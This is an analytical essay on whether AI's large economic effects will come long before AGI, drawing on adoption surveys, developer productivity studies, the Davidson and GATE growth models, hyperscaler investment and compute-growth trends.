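The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The question used to cover only the use of AI to produce goods and services, but it now covers any business function. On the broader question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, six percentage points a year, it would take another 12 years to reach 95%.

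That projection is crude, because adoption of new technologies often speeds up before it levels off. The survey also counts firms rather than tasks. A company with one employee who uses a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated half its work, so even 95% on this measure would be far from AI doing 95% of economic tasks.

Large companies are moving faster, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, which surveyed managers about their own companies. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40%, up from 27% a year earlier, were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with little supervision. The share of all companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

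Flat profit figures are weaker evidence of disappointing results than they seem. The 37% figure does not distinguish between a company whose profits rose by 0.1% and one whose profits rose by 10%, so the average effect may have grown. Competition can also pass the benefits to customers. If every accounting firm halves its costs and then its prices, the firms may earn no more than before, even though the economy has gained. The costs of reorganising work also come before most of the benefits, as they did with the steam engine and the electric generator.

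*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows more directly where the gains disappear. The study combines data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with records of their AI use. It uses a matched event study, which compares developers who start using a tool with similar developers who do not, before and after the start date. Its main measure of coding activity is commits, the changes that developers save to a project.

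In one study, tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work largely on their own brought it to 180%. The increases in finished software were much smaller, at 50% for projects and 30% for releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. At these rates, a developer who used to make 100 commits and release ten versions would now make 280 commits and release 13.

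Demirer and his co-authors also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Part of the limit may therefore be that users have only so much time for apps. However, total use does not measure how good an app is, and marketplaces leave out the software that companies write for themselves. People may also start using an AI tool just when they are about to write more code, which would bias the estimates for individual developers. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it.

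Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to people remaining a bottleneck in later stages of the work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. Davidson's value of −0.5 for *p* corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.67, while an elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to a *p* of −3. With −3 in the formula, the maximum gain from automating half of all tasks falls from 8 times to about 2.5 times, and the maximum gain from automating 75% falls from 64 times to about 6.3 times.

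The study's elasticity measures how AI and people work together on software, while Davidson needs one that measures how easily tasks throughout the economy replace one another. Replacement also becomes easier once firms have had time to change how they work. Even so, the study suggests that his maximum is too high for the first few years after AI takes over a task.

None of this evidence establishes how capable AI is. Low adoption could mean that AI cannot do most tasks well enough, or that firms have not yet reorganised around a system that can. Davidson's definition of 20%-AI helps separate these explanations because it allows a year for the necessary engineering and changes to workflows. If many firms had made AI a priority for well over a year and still could not use it profitably for much of their work, that would be evidence that 20%-AI did not yet exist. The Census survey cannot show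 this because it has no question about how hard firms have tried.

### Whether better AI speeds up its own adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will diffuse slowly through the economy. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products across the economy. Researchers may invent methods quickly, but organisations, professions and laws change only as fast as people do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

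Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because the necessary evidence of safety takes time to collect.

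Unlike electric motors, which could not help design the new factory, AI may be able to do much of the work of its own introduction, such as connecting old databases, writing instructions and training staff. Davidson expects weaker systems to face longer delays than stronger ones, since employers have to redesign jobs around a system that can do only part of them. He also suggests that superhuman AI could honestly persuade regulators to allow its wider use, for example to cure diseases. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects AI products to need so little development time that firms can profit from each generation before a much better one replaces it.

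This reply is convincing for engineering costs but less so for trust and law. A hospital does not become less liable because a system is more capable, and a government may have more reason to restrict a more powerful system. Better reasoning also cannot remove all of the waiting from tasks that involve physical trials or long-term results.

Software is a good place to look for early evidence of whether better AI removes obstacles to its own use, because developers can adopt new tools quickly and regulators rarely interfere. If it does, the increase in releases should catch up with the increase in commits as agents learn to test and review code. After three generations of tools, the gap was still wide, although programmers had had little time to adapt to the newest one.

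Which systems spread quickly also matters for the three claims. If only systems close to AGI can overcome the obstacles to adoption, most economic effects will arrive just before or after AGI. Large effects decades before AGI require much weaker systems to spread widely, and the argument that better AI speeds up its own adoption applies least to those systems.

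## From economic effects to investment

The argument against a long interval depends on what investors do once AI is valuable. If AI added trillions of dollars a year to output but little of that money went into larger training runs, AGI could still be decades away. Davidson thought this unlikely because the potential gains were so large. In 2023, companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while he believed that systems short of AGI could raise world output by tens of trillions.

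He expected the money to come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue, or from outsiders impressed by demonstrations. The Full Takeoff Model replaces both processes with a rule for when spending speeds up and by how much.

### The wake-up rule

Under this rule, investors "wake up" when AI could profitably automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. From then on, world spending on computing hardware doubles about every three years. Davidson based this rate partly on the growth of chip makers' revenue and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

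The largest training run also takes a growing share of the world's chips. Davidson says this share roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, but he also gives a growth rate of 72%, which is only about a doubling. Spending on a single run can rise to about 1% of world output, though the simulations usually reach AGI before then.

Research spending also grows faster after wake-up. Labour and equipment for hardware research grow by 17% a year, up from about 4%, and total spending on this research is capped at 1% of world output. Labour in software research grows by 25% a year, up from about 20%. Hardware progress in the model depends on all the research done so far, so the faster spending takes time to have an effect. Cumulative hardware research takes about eight years after wake-up to start growing by more than 10% a year.

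Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky". Once investors have woken up, their spending follows the schedule even if AI turns out to be unprofitable. AI's results affect this spending only through the size of the economy. If world economic growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending on training grows four percentage points faster.

The trigger for increased investment depends on what AI could do, but the simulation has no delay in deployment, so AI is already adding to output when investors respond. In reality, firms may take years to adopt AI, and the model cannot show whether investors would respond to AI's potential or wait for results.

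### Investment as a choice

Epoch AI's economic model GATE has no wake-up rule. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an imaginary planner who runs the world economy and decides each year how to divide output. The planner can let people consume it or invest it in computing hardware, hardware research, software research or ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The aim is to maximise

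**∫ e^(−(β − n)t) · [c(t)^(1 − η) − 1] / (1 − η) dt**

Here *c* is consumption per person, *n* is population growth and *β* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year by default. The parameter *η* describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, another dollar is worth 37% as much once consumption has doubled. The planner therefore gives up consumption today only if the investment makes people in the future much richer.

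AI can do this in two ways. Computing power used for training increases the share of tasks AI can perform, while computing power used for running AI supplies more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already perform. As in Davidson's model, tasks that still need people limit the gain. In GATE, the exponent that describes how easily tasks replace one another is −0.65. This makes its bottlenecks slightly tighter than those in Davidson's model, where the exponent is −0.5, but much looser than those implied by Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software, which corresponds to −3.

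Buying chips quickly is expensive because suppliers have to build factories and find specialised equipment. If *x* is the new capacity bought in a year as a multiple of existing capacity, and suppliers need about a year to adjust, the price of each unit rises by a factor of

**[(1 + x)^χ − 1] / (χx)**

*GATE* uses values of *χ* above 2. With an illustrative value of 3, adding 10% to capacity costs about 10% more per unit than usual. Doubling capacity costs 2.3 times the usual price per unit, and quadrupling it costs seven times the usual price per unit. Chips also lose about 30% of their value each year, compared with 6.5% for ordinary capital, so buyers have to recover the cost quickly.

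In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power is needed to automate each task. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about this. For example, the planner may believe there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and so invest more cautiously until a training run is large enough to settle the question. Another setting makes research look less productive to the planner than it is, to imitate companies that ignore benefits they cannot keep for themselves.

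### What GATE predicts

With the default settings, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The world economy then grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, consider that growth rate extremely unlikely, although both worked on the model. They explain the investment by how much full automation would be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so by a rough calculation, spending $25 trillion is worthwhile if it brings full automation forward by more than six months.

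Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, stresses that this investment comes before AI produces much of value. The planner moves resources from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres because of what they will eventually make possible. Growth then rises to 2–20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year while AI takes over more tasks.

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the results less extreme. When they made research look only a tenth as productive as it is, investment in the first year barely changed, probably because this setting does not affect the return on chips. Adding the 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks reduced investment to about 15% of world output. They also prevented workers from moving to other tasks when AI took over their own. Even so, the economy was growing by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% around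 full automation.

These results are too far from actual investment to be a forecast. According to *GATE*, the world saves about 27% of its output, so the default plan would put nearly all of that saving into AI and leave almost nothing for houses, roads or other machinery. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less, including fear of regulation or special taxes, the cost of robots and conformism, but they do not know which matters most. They still take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap could equally mean that investors know about obstacles the model omits.

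The model's omissions include delays in adopting AI, the robots needed for physical work and the market power of AI companies. The model also leaves out ways AI could speed up growth, such as by improving other technologies. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, admired its treatment of technology but doubted that the relationship between people and AI would stay fixed. He thought many of the model's predictions could change if a system that assists an experienced worker today might later supervise or replace that worker. He also pointed out that a planner's decisions are a poor guide to how competing companies will invest. Companies may invest too little because competitors copy their discoveries, or too much because each hopes to become a monopolist.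 They also ignore some of the harm their systems could do, so faster investment is not necessarily better for society.

GATE matters to the three claims mainly because it shows that investors who are confident AI will have large effects do best to invest before those effects appear. Ryan Greenblatt, another reviewer, thought GATE also showed better than earlier takeoff models how companies could earn money from automation and invest it in more chip factories.

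### Actual spending and revenue

Actual investment has grown much faster than under Davidson's rule, though it remains far below GATE's plan. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

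| | Amount | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's default plan for 2025 | $25 trillion | 24% |
| GATE with uncertainty and undervalued research | about $16 trillion | 15% |
| Four companies, 2025 | $410 billion | 0.4% |
| Four companies, planned for 2026 | $725 billion | 0.7% |

The four companies' shares are their spending divided by GATE's figure for world output, $110 trillion. Doubling every three years would have taken their spending from $410 billion to about $517 billion in 2026. The comparison with Davidson's rule is imperfect because the companies also spend on buildings, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, while the rule covers computing hardware worldwide. Even so, a difference of about $200 billion in one year is large enough to matter.

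The revenue of the leading AI developers has also grown quickly, but the figures are less reliable. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. In August 2026, The Business Times reported more than $40 billion. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September. Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion at the end of July.

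None of these revenue figures comes from audited accounts. Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so a company whose sales are rising quickly has earned much less than its annualised figure over the past year. OpenAI's apparent increase from $40 billion to $70 billion within two months may also reflect different ways of counting.

### Investment ahead of the trigger

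If the highest figures are right, the two developers have combined annualised revenue of about $135 billion, less than 5% of the $3 trillion in Davidson's trigger. Other companies also sell AI, and customers presumably gain more than they pay. But these two companies' products alone would add $3 trillion a year only if customers gained about $22 for every dollar they spent.

AI may still meet the trigger, which depends on what it could do within a year of serious effort. Perhaps it could already automate 6% of cognitive tasks, but firms have been slow to use it. In that case, investors stepped up spending roughly when the rule implies they should. If AI cannot yet automate that many tasks, they did so early. The available evidence on adoption is not enough to tell which is right.

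On either reading, investment sped up long before AI had the effects in the first claim, which begin at about $10 trillion a year. The four companies could afford this because their advertising, cloud computing, software and retail businesses were already profitable. Expecting large effects can therefore be enough to cause a large increase in investment before those effects occur.

Early investment makes it harder for all three claims to be true, because training runs can approach the size needed for AGI before AI has transformed the economy. If AGI arrives before that transformation, the first claim is false. If AGI arrives later, early investment could lengthen the interval between the two, because growth in investment that happens before AI has huge effects cannot speed up progress afterwards. When AI investment was in the tens of billions of dollars, raising it to 10% of world output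 would have required at least a 100-fold increase, but from $725 billion it would require about a 15-fold increase.

### What interest rates suggest about expectations

If investors are acting on expectations, market prices may show how widely others share them. GATE can't be used to check this because it has no market prices, as *GATE* acknowledges. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in the future, or who expect AI to kill everyone, have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. Chow and his co-authors argued that low long-term rates therefore showed that markets did not expect AGI within the next few decades.

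For a saver with the same preferences as GATE's planner, the real interest rate is

**r = β + ηg**

where *g* is expected growth in consumption per person. With *η* at 1.45, each additional percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by about one and a half points. In 2025, 30-year US government bonds that protect against inflation yielded between 2% and 3%, which is hard to reconcile with a confident expectation of explosive growth.

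A modest chance of explosive growth is much harder to detect. Suppose investors think growth may be 20% a year instead of 3% for ten of the next 30 years. Using the same preferences, the effect on the 30-year rate depends heavily on how likely they think this is:

| Probability of the boom | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.0 percentage points |
| 100% | 8.2 percentage points |

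The effect is small at 10% because savers value a bond most in futures where they are poorer, so its price mostly reflects what happens without a boom. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or inflation risk could easily hide a movement of 0.3 points.

The formula also fits the present economy badly, since with 3% growth and GATE's default values it gives a real rate of more than 9%. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If only a few investors expect AGI, they may be unable to move the whole bond market, because a bet against long-term bonds can lose money for years before others agree. So although low rates are good evidence that most investors were not confident of explosive growth, they are weak evidence about whether those investors were right.

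Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. Under the preferences assumed in GATE, the second effect is stronger for the economy as a whole, so a claim on all future consumption would be worth about 16 times this year's consumption if growth were 3% forever, but only about 10.5 times at 10%. A high share price for one AI company may mean only that investors expect it to take business from others.

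### Why the growth in spending could stop

Investment that depends on expectations can collapse when those expectations change. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, and investment fell sharply after 2000. AI companies could also cut investment sharply if new models disappointed customers or lenders lost patience. Much of the cable was still useful years later, but chips that lose 30% of their value each year would be worth only about a third of their original price after three years.

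GATE cannot simulate such a collapse. Its planner may consider it possible that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, but *GATE* assumes that AI can in fact automate all of them. The model can therefore show how uncertainty delays investment, but not what happens when optimistic investors are wrong.

An investment collapse before AI has large economic effects may delay both those effects and AGI, leaving the time between them much the same. A collapse would lengthen that interval only if investment stayed low after AI was already adding trillions of dollars a year to the economy. By then, investors would have strong evidence that the technology works, so a loss of confidence alone would be a less convincing explanation for low investment.

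A better explanation for a shortfall in investment would be that AI companies cannot keep enough of the value they create. If AI added $10 trillion a year to output and developers received 5% of it, they would earn $500 billion, less than the four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Competition could keep their share this low by forcing prices down to the cost of running the models. AI could then add a lot to output while private investors had little reason to pay for the next generation. Governments or companies that use AI heavily might still pay for it.

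Even very profitable investment cannot outgrow the economy for long. If the economy kept growing at 3% and the four companies' spending at 77% a year, that spending would pass 10% of world output in about five years and all of it in a little over nine. At the growth rate in Davidson's rule, reaching 10% would take more than 13 years. Once investment reaches the largest share of output people are willing to give up, it can grow only as fast as the economy. It would then double in about 23 years if the economy grew at 3%, or in about six if AI had raised growth to 12%. Training runs could still grow faster than investment, but only through cheaper computing, better algorithms or a larger share of the available chips.

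## From investment to training compute

Money spent on AI chips enlarges the largest training run only if some of those chips work on it. Davidson splits the size of the run, before any gain from better software, into three factors:

**FLOP in the largest run = world spending on chips × share of chips in the run × FLOP per dollar**

World spending and FLOP per dollar can keep growing for a long time, though either may slow down. The share of the world's chips used by a single training run can't grow for as long, because it can't exceed 100%.

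### A larger share of the world's chips

Suppose the largest run uses 0.1% of the world's chips. Raising that share to 1% makes the run ten times as large, and raising it to 10% makes the run 100 times as large, without anyone producing another chip. A developer can raise its share as quickly as it can get chips away from other users. Once the share reaches its maximum, the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's total computing power.

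Davidson estimated that in 2023 developers could still raise the share by three to four orders of magnitude, but that by 2030 they could raise it by only one or two. In his simplified calculation, which ignores AI's help with research, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and by 0.4 once it reaches its cap. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude then takes about eight years, because raising the share provides only one of the four. Crossing a gap of two takes two to three years, because raising the share provides half of the increase.

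A low training requirement for AGI therefore shortens the interval in another way besides narrowing the gap. If AGI is easy to train, the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips when 20%-AI arrives, and developers can close much of the remaining gap by putting a larger share into one run. If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, they will probably have made most of that increase by then. They will also have made more of it by then if they invest heavily before AI has large economic effects.

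Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. By a rough calculation, they would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations if they ran for a year at 30% of their peak speed, or 300 times as many as the largest known training run. A run that used a tenth of that capacity would be 30 times as large as the largest so far. That leaves room for training runs to grow by 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude, which is already close to what Davidson expected for 2030.

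Much of the world's computing power is still used outside the leading AI companies. By Epoch AI's tentative estimate, OpenAI used 10–15% of it at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest runs image generators, openly available language models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, among other things. A developer can gain computing power quickly by renting another company's chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s.

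This room could disappear within a few years. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their amount every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

A company also uses its chips for much more than training its next model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs accounted for 12% of R&D compute spending at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax.

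OpenAI could in principle have made its final runs several times larger by cutting back on experiments, but it uses those experiments to find better algorithms. The figures are also in dollars, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

### How fast computing power has grown

Epoch AI publishes most of the public measurements. The table combines its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, with its estimates of the world's total computing power and of the computing power and electricity supply of the largest data centres. The yearly growth rates for data centres are calculated from doubling times of seven and ten months.

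| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | recent trend |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| World's total AI computing power | about 3× | 2025 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
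| Electricity supply of the largest data centre | 2.3× | since mid-2024 |

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold a year, almost exactly the measured growth in training compute. If developers stopped raising their budgets, training compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

Training runs have also grown faster than the world's computing power, so the largest runs have taken up a growing share of it. Part of the fivefold annual growth therefore comes from this rising share, a gain that developers can make only once. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year and total computing power threefold, the share of the largest run will rise from 0.3% to 10% in a little under seven years.

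The figure for training runs is less reliable for recent years than the figures for chips and data centres. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth could have slowed or sped up since Grok 4 without outsiders noticing.

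The hardware for much larger training runs exists. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 30% of peak speed, it could perform 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, seven times as many as Grok 4's training took.

Signs of a slowdown are mixed. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI saw some evidence that growth had slowed further, but this slowdown was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips goes on sale. Growth at the largest sites also looks set to slow. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre would have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times that of Colossus 2. At that rate, the computing power of the largest site would double about every 11 months instead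 of every seven, though another company might build a larger one by then.

### What could slow the next training runs

In 2025, chip makers could produce more processors than they could turn into finished AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the limits were very fast memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins stacks of that memory to the processor. Supply was still tight in 2026, when the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%. When chips are this scarce, some of investors' extra spending raises prices instead of output.

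Supply can still increase quickly. Google designs its AI chips with the chip company Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful designs accounted for the rest.

Data centres need electricity as well as chips, and the largest now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Computing power at the largest site has grown faster than its electricity supply because chips have become more efficient. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a company that wants to use one in 2029 has to start building by about 2027, before it knows how much it will earn from its next models.

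This uncertainty is central to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Investors could pay for a run several orders of magnitude larger all at once, but that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and they do not know what it would earn. They are more likely to pay for a somewhat larger run, release the model and see how well it sells before investing more. As projects get larger, each of these rounds takes longer. Compute grows 4.6-fold a year if developers need 18 months for every tenfold increase, but only 2.2-fold if they need three years.

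Developers have also increased training compute by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown by about 40% a year since 2020 and will reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, a fivefold yearly increase in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

The limit exists because a developer that starts a long run has to commit to its chips and algorithms early. Suppose these improve at a continuous rate *g* and cannot change during the run. For a run that lasts *d* years and finishes on a given date, effective compute is then proportional to

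**d × e^(−gd)**

This is largest when *d* equals 1/*g*. If software efficiency triples each year and FLOP per dollar grows by 49%, *g* is about 1.5 and the best run length is eight months, close to Epoch AI's limit. If both improved at half that rate, the best length would be 16 months. Slower progress makes longer runs worthwhile, which would partly offset the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculates that if developers accepted runs of up to three years, they would not reach that limit until around 2031.

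As AI becomes more useful, serving customers increasingly competes with training for the same chips. A company that moves chips from customers to training gives up revenue that could pay for its next data centre. Its own researchers want more computing power too. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Newer hardware eases the conflict somewhat. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power in general.

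A shortage of data could make larger training runs less worthwhile even if chips were plentiful. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP might work best with 400 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, contained an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including low-quality text. Training on the same text several times helps make up for the shortage, and the calculation applies less to models that also learn from practice tasks.

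Developers can expect delays from all these physical limits, but companies can relieve most of them within a few years by building more factories, power plants and data centres. Money is a more lasting limit. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer gain a larger share of the world's chips, yearly AI investment would have to more than double each year for their computing power to keep growing fourfold annually. Investment would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

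That condition is close to the first claim. If AI is adding $10 trillion or more a year to output by then, investors may be able to keep training runs growing quickly. If its effects are still modest, growth in compute will probably have to slow.

### What slower growth does to the interval

A slowdown in the growth of training compute could nearly double the time between 20%-AI and AGI. For example, suppose AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20%-AI, and software efficiency triples every year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and developers cross the gap in about 3.4 years. If training compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, roughly what cheaper chips provide when budgets stay flat, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year and crossing the gap takes about 6.1 years.

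This calculation assumes constant growth rates, no delay between having enough compute and finishing AGI, and software progress that does not depend on compute growth, so it is not a forecast. The last assumption is doubtful because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The right-hand column below instead assumes that software progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Time to cross the gap if software keeps tripling | Time to cross the gap if software slows with compute |
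|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 2.5× | 4.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 1.5× | 6.1 years | 13.5 years |
| None | 8.4 years | Never |

With flat budgets, whether software progress depends on compute makes a difference of more than seven years.

### AGI before the slowdown, or much later

Some forecasters argue that AGI will arrive either before growth in compute slows or much later, and the table suggests why. Effective compute now grows by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. With flat budgets, it would grow by 0.65 if software efficiency kept tripling each year and by 0.3 if software progress slowed with compute. Someone who thinks the training requirement is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude within a wide range should therefore consider AGI 44% to 75% less likely to arrive in any given year after the slowdown than in a year before it.

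In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thinks developers can still make large gains by spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. They could raise this spending about tenfold before it matched what they spend on the earlier stage of training, and GPT-4.5 showed that they could afford another tenfold increase beyond that. Shifting spending to reinforcement learning, like using a larger share of the world's chips, allows fast growth for only a few years.

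Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put numbers on the delay. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model, this horizon depends on effective compute, while algorithms improve according to

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ**

Here *A* is the efficiency of algorithms and *E* is the computing power available for experiments. A larger *β* means improvements get harder to find at a faster rate, and a larger *λ* means extra experiments help more. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at *λ*/*β* times that rate. Researchers need more and more experiments to keep improving algorithms at the same pace, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

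Whitfill and his co-authors then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth continues at roughly its earlier rate until about 2028 and then slows. If the earlier trend in time horizons continued, AI would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2029. With the slowdown, this would happen in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years instead of four. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

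Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. In both families, the time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model predicts, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider this evidence decisive. It also cannot test the more important assumption, that algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, because the algorithms don't vary within a family.

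The reply to these forecasts is that software progress may continue. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates how fast AI would progress if investment in it stopped growing as a share of the economy. Algorithms would still improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years. In a response, someone who appears to be Ord agrees that progress would not stop but says that losing compute growth lengthens timelines "somewhat".

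Past efficiency gains do not show how much software progress depends on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2 on a basic measure of language prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers' computing power for experiments also grew rapidly throughout those years, and the paper points out that algorithmic progress has historically relied on this growth.

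AI might break this dependence by doing so much research that software progress accelerates on existing chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues there is a good chance of this, though it presents the argument as a rough research note. Whitfill and his co-authors assume this won't happen, so their forecast applies only until it does.

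### Whether the interval could last decades

If training budgets stay flat and software keeps tripling, the gap between 20%-AI and AGI would have to be 13 orders of magnitude for the interval to last 20 years. The upper end of Davidson's range is eight. If software slowed along with compute, a gap of about six would be enough. So the interval could last two decades without an extreme gap, but only if software progress depends heavily on compute and training budgets stay flat throughout.

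Flat budgets for that long are hard to reconcile with the first claim. If AI raised world economic growth to 12% a year and training budgets kept pace with the economy, training compute would grow almost 1.7-fold a year. Developers would then cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in about 11 years instead of 13.5, even if software progress slowed along with compute growth. Budgets would stay flat only if something, such as fierce price competition or a legal limit on training, held back spending on training while AI was transforming the economy.

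The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it begins. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year until late 2030 and 1.5-fold a year after that. Suppose also that 20%-AI takes 10³² FLOP and AGI takes 10³⁶, as in Davidson's best-guess scenario. Starting from 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute in late 2026, developers reach 20%-AI around the end of 2028. AGI follows about 4.6 years later if software efficiency keeps tripling each year, and 7.8 years later if its growth slows with compute. Even a permanent slowdown adds only a few years, because developers cross more than half of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, before it begins.

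If growth slowed before 20%-AI, 20%-AI would arrive later and the whole interval would pass at the slower pace. A forecast that AGI is far away therefore doesn't imply a long interval. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. That forecast could be right even if most of those years passed before AI had large economic effects.

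## From automated research to faster AI progress

How quickly developers cross the gap to AGI depends partly on how fast software improves. The calculations so far have assumed that software either keeps its past pace or slows along with compute. It could also speed up, because AI can do some of the research that improves AI. The result could be a modest gain in researchers' productivity or a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people.

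### The research equation

Most models of this feedback start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

**dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)**

Here *A* is software efficiency, and the left-hand side is how fast it improves. *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant. Whitfill and his co-authors used the same equation for their forecast of a compute slowdown, with computing power for experiments in place of *R*.

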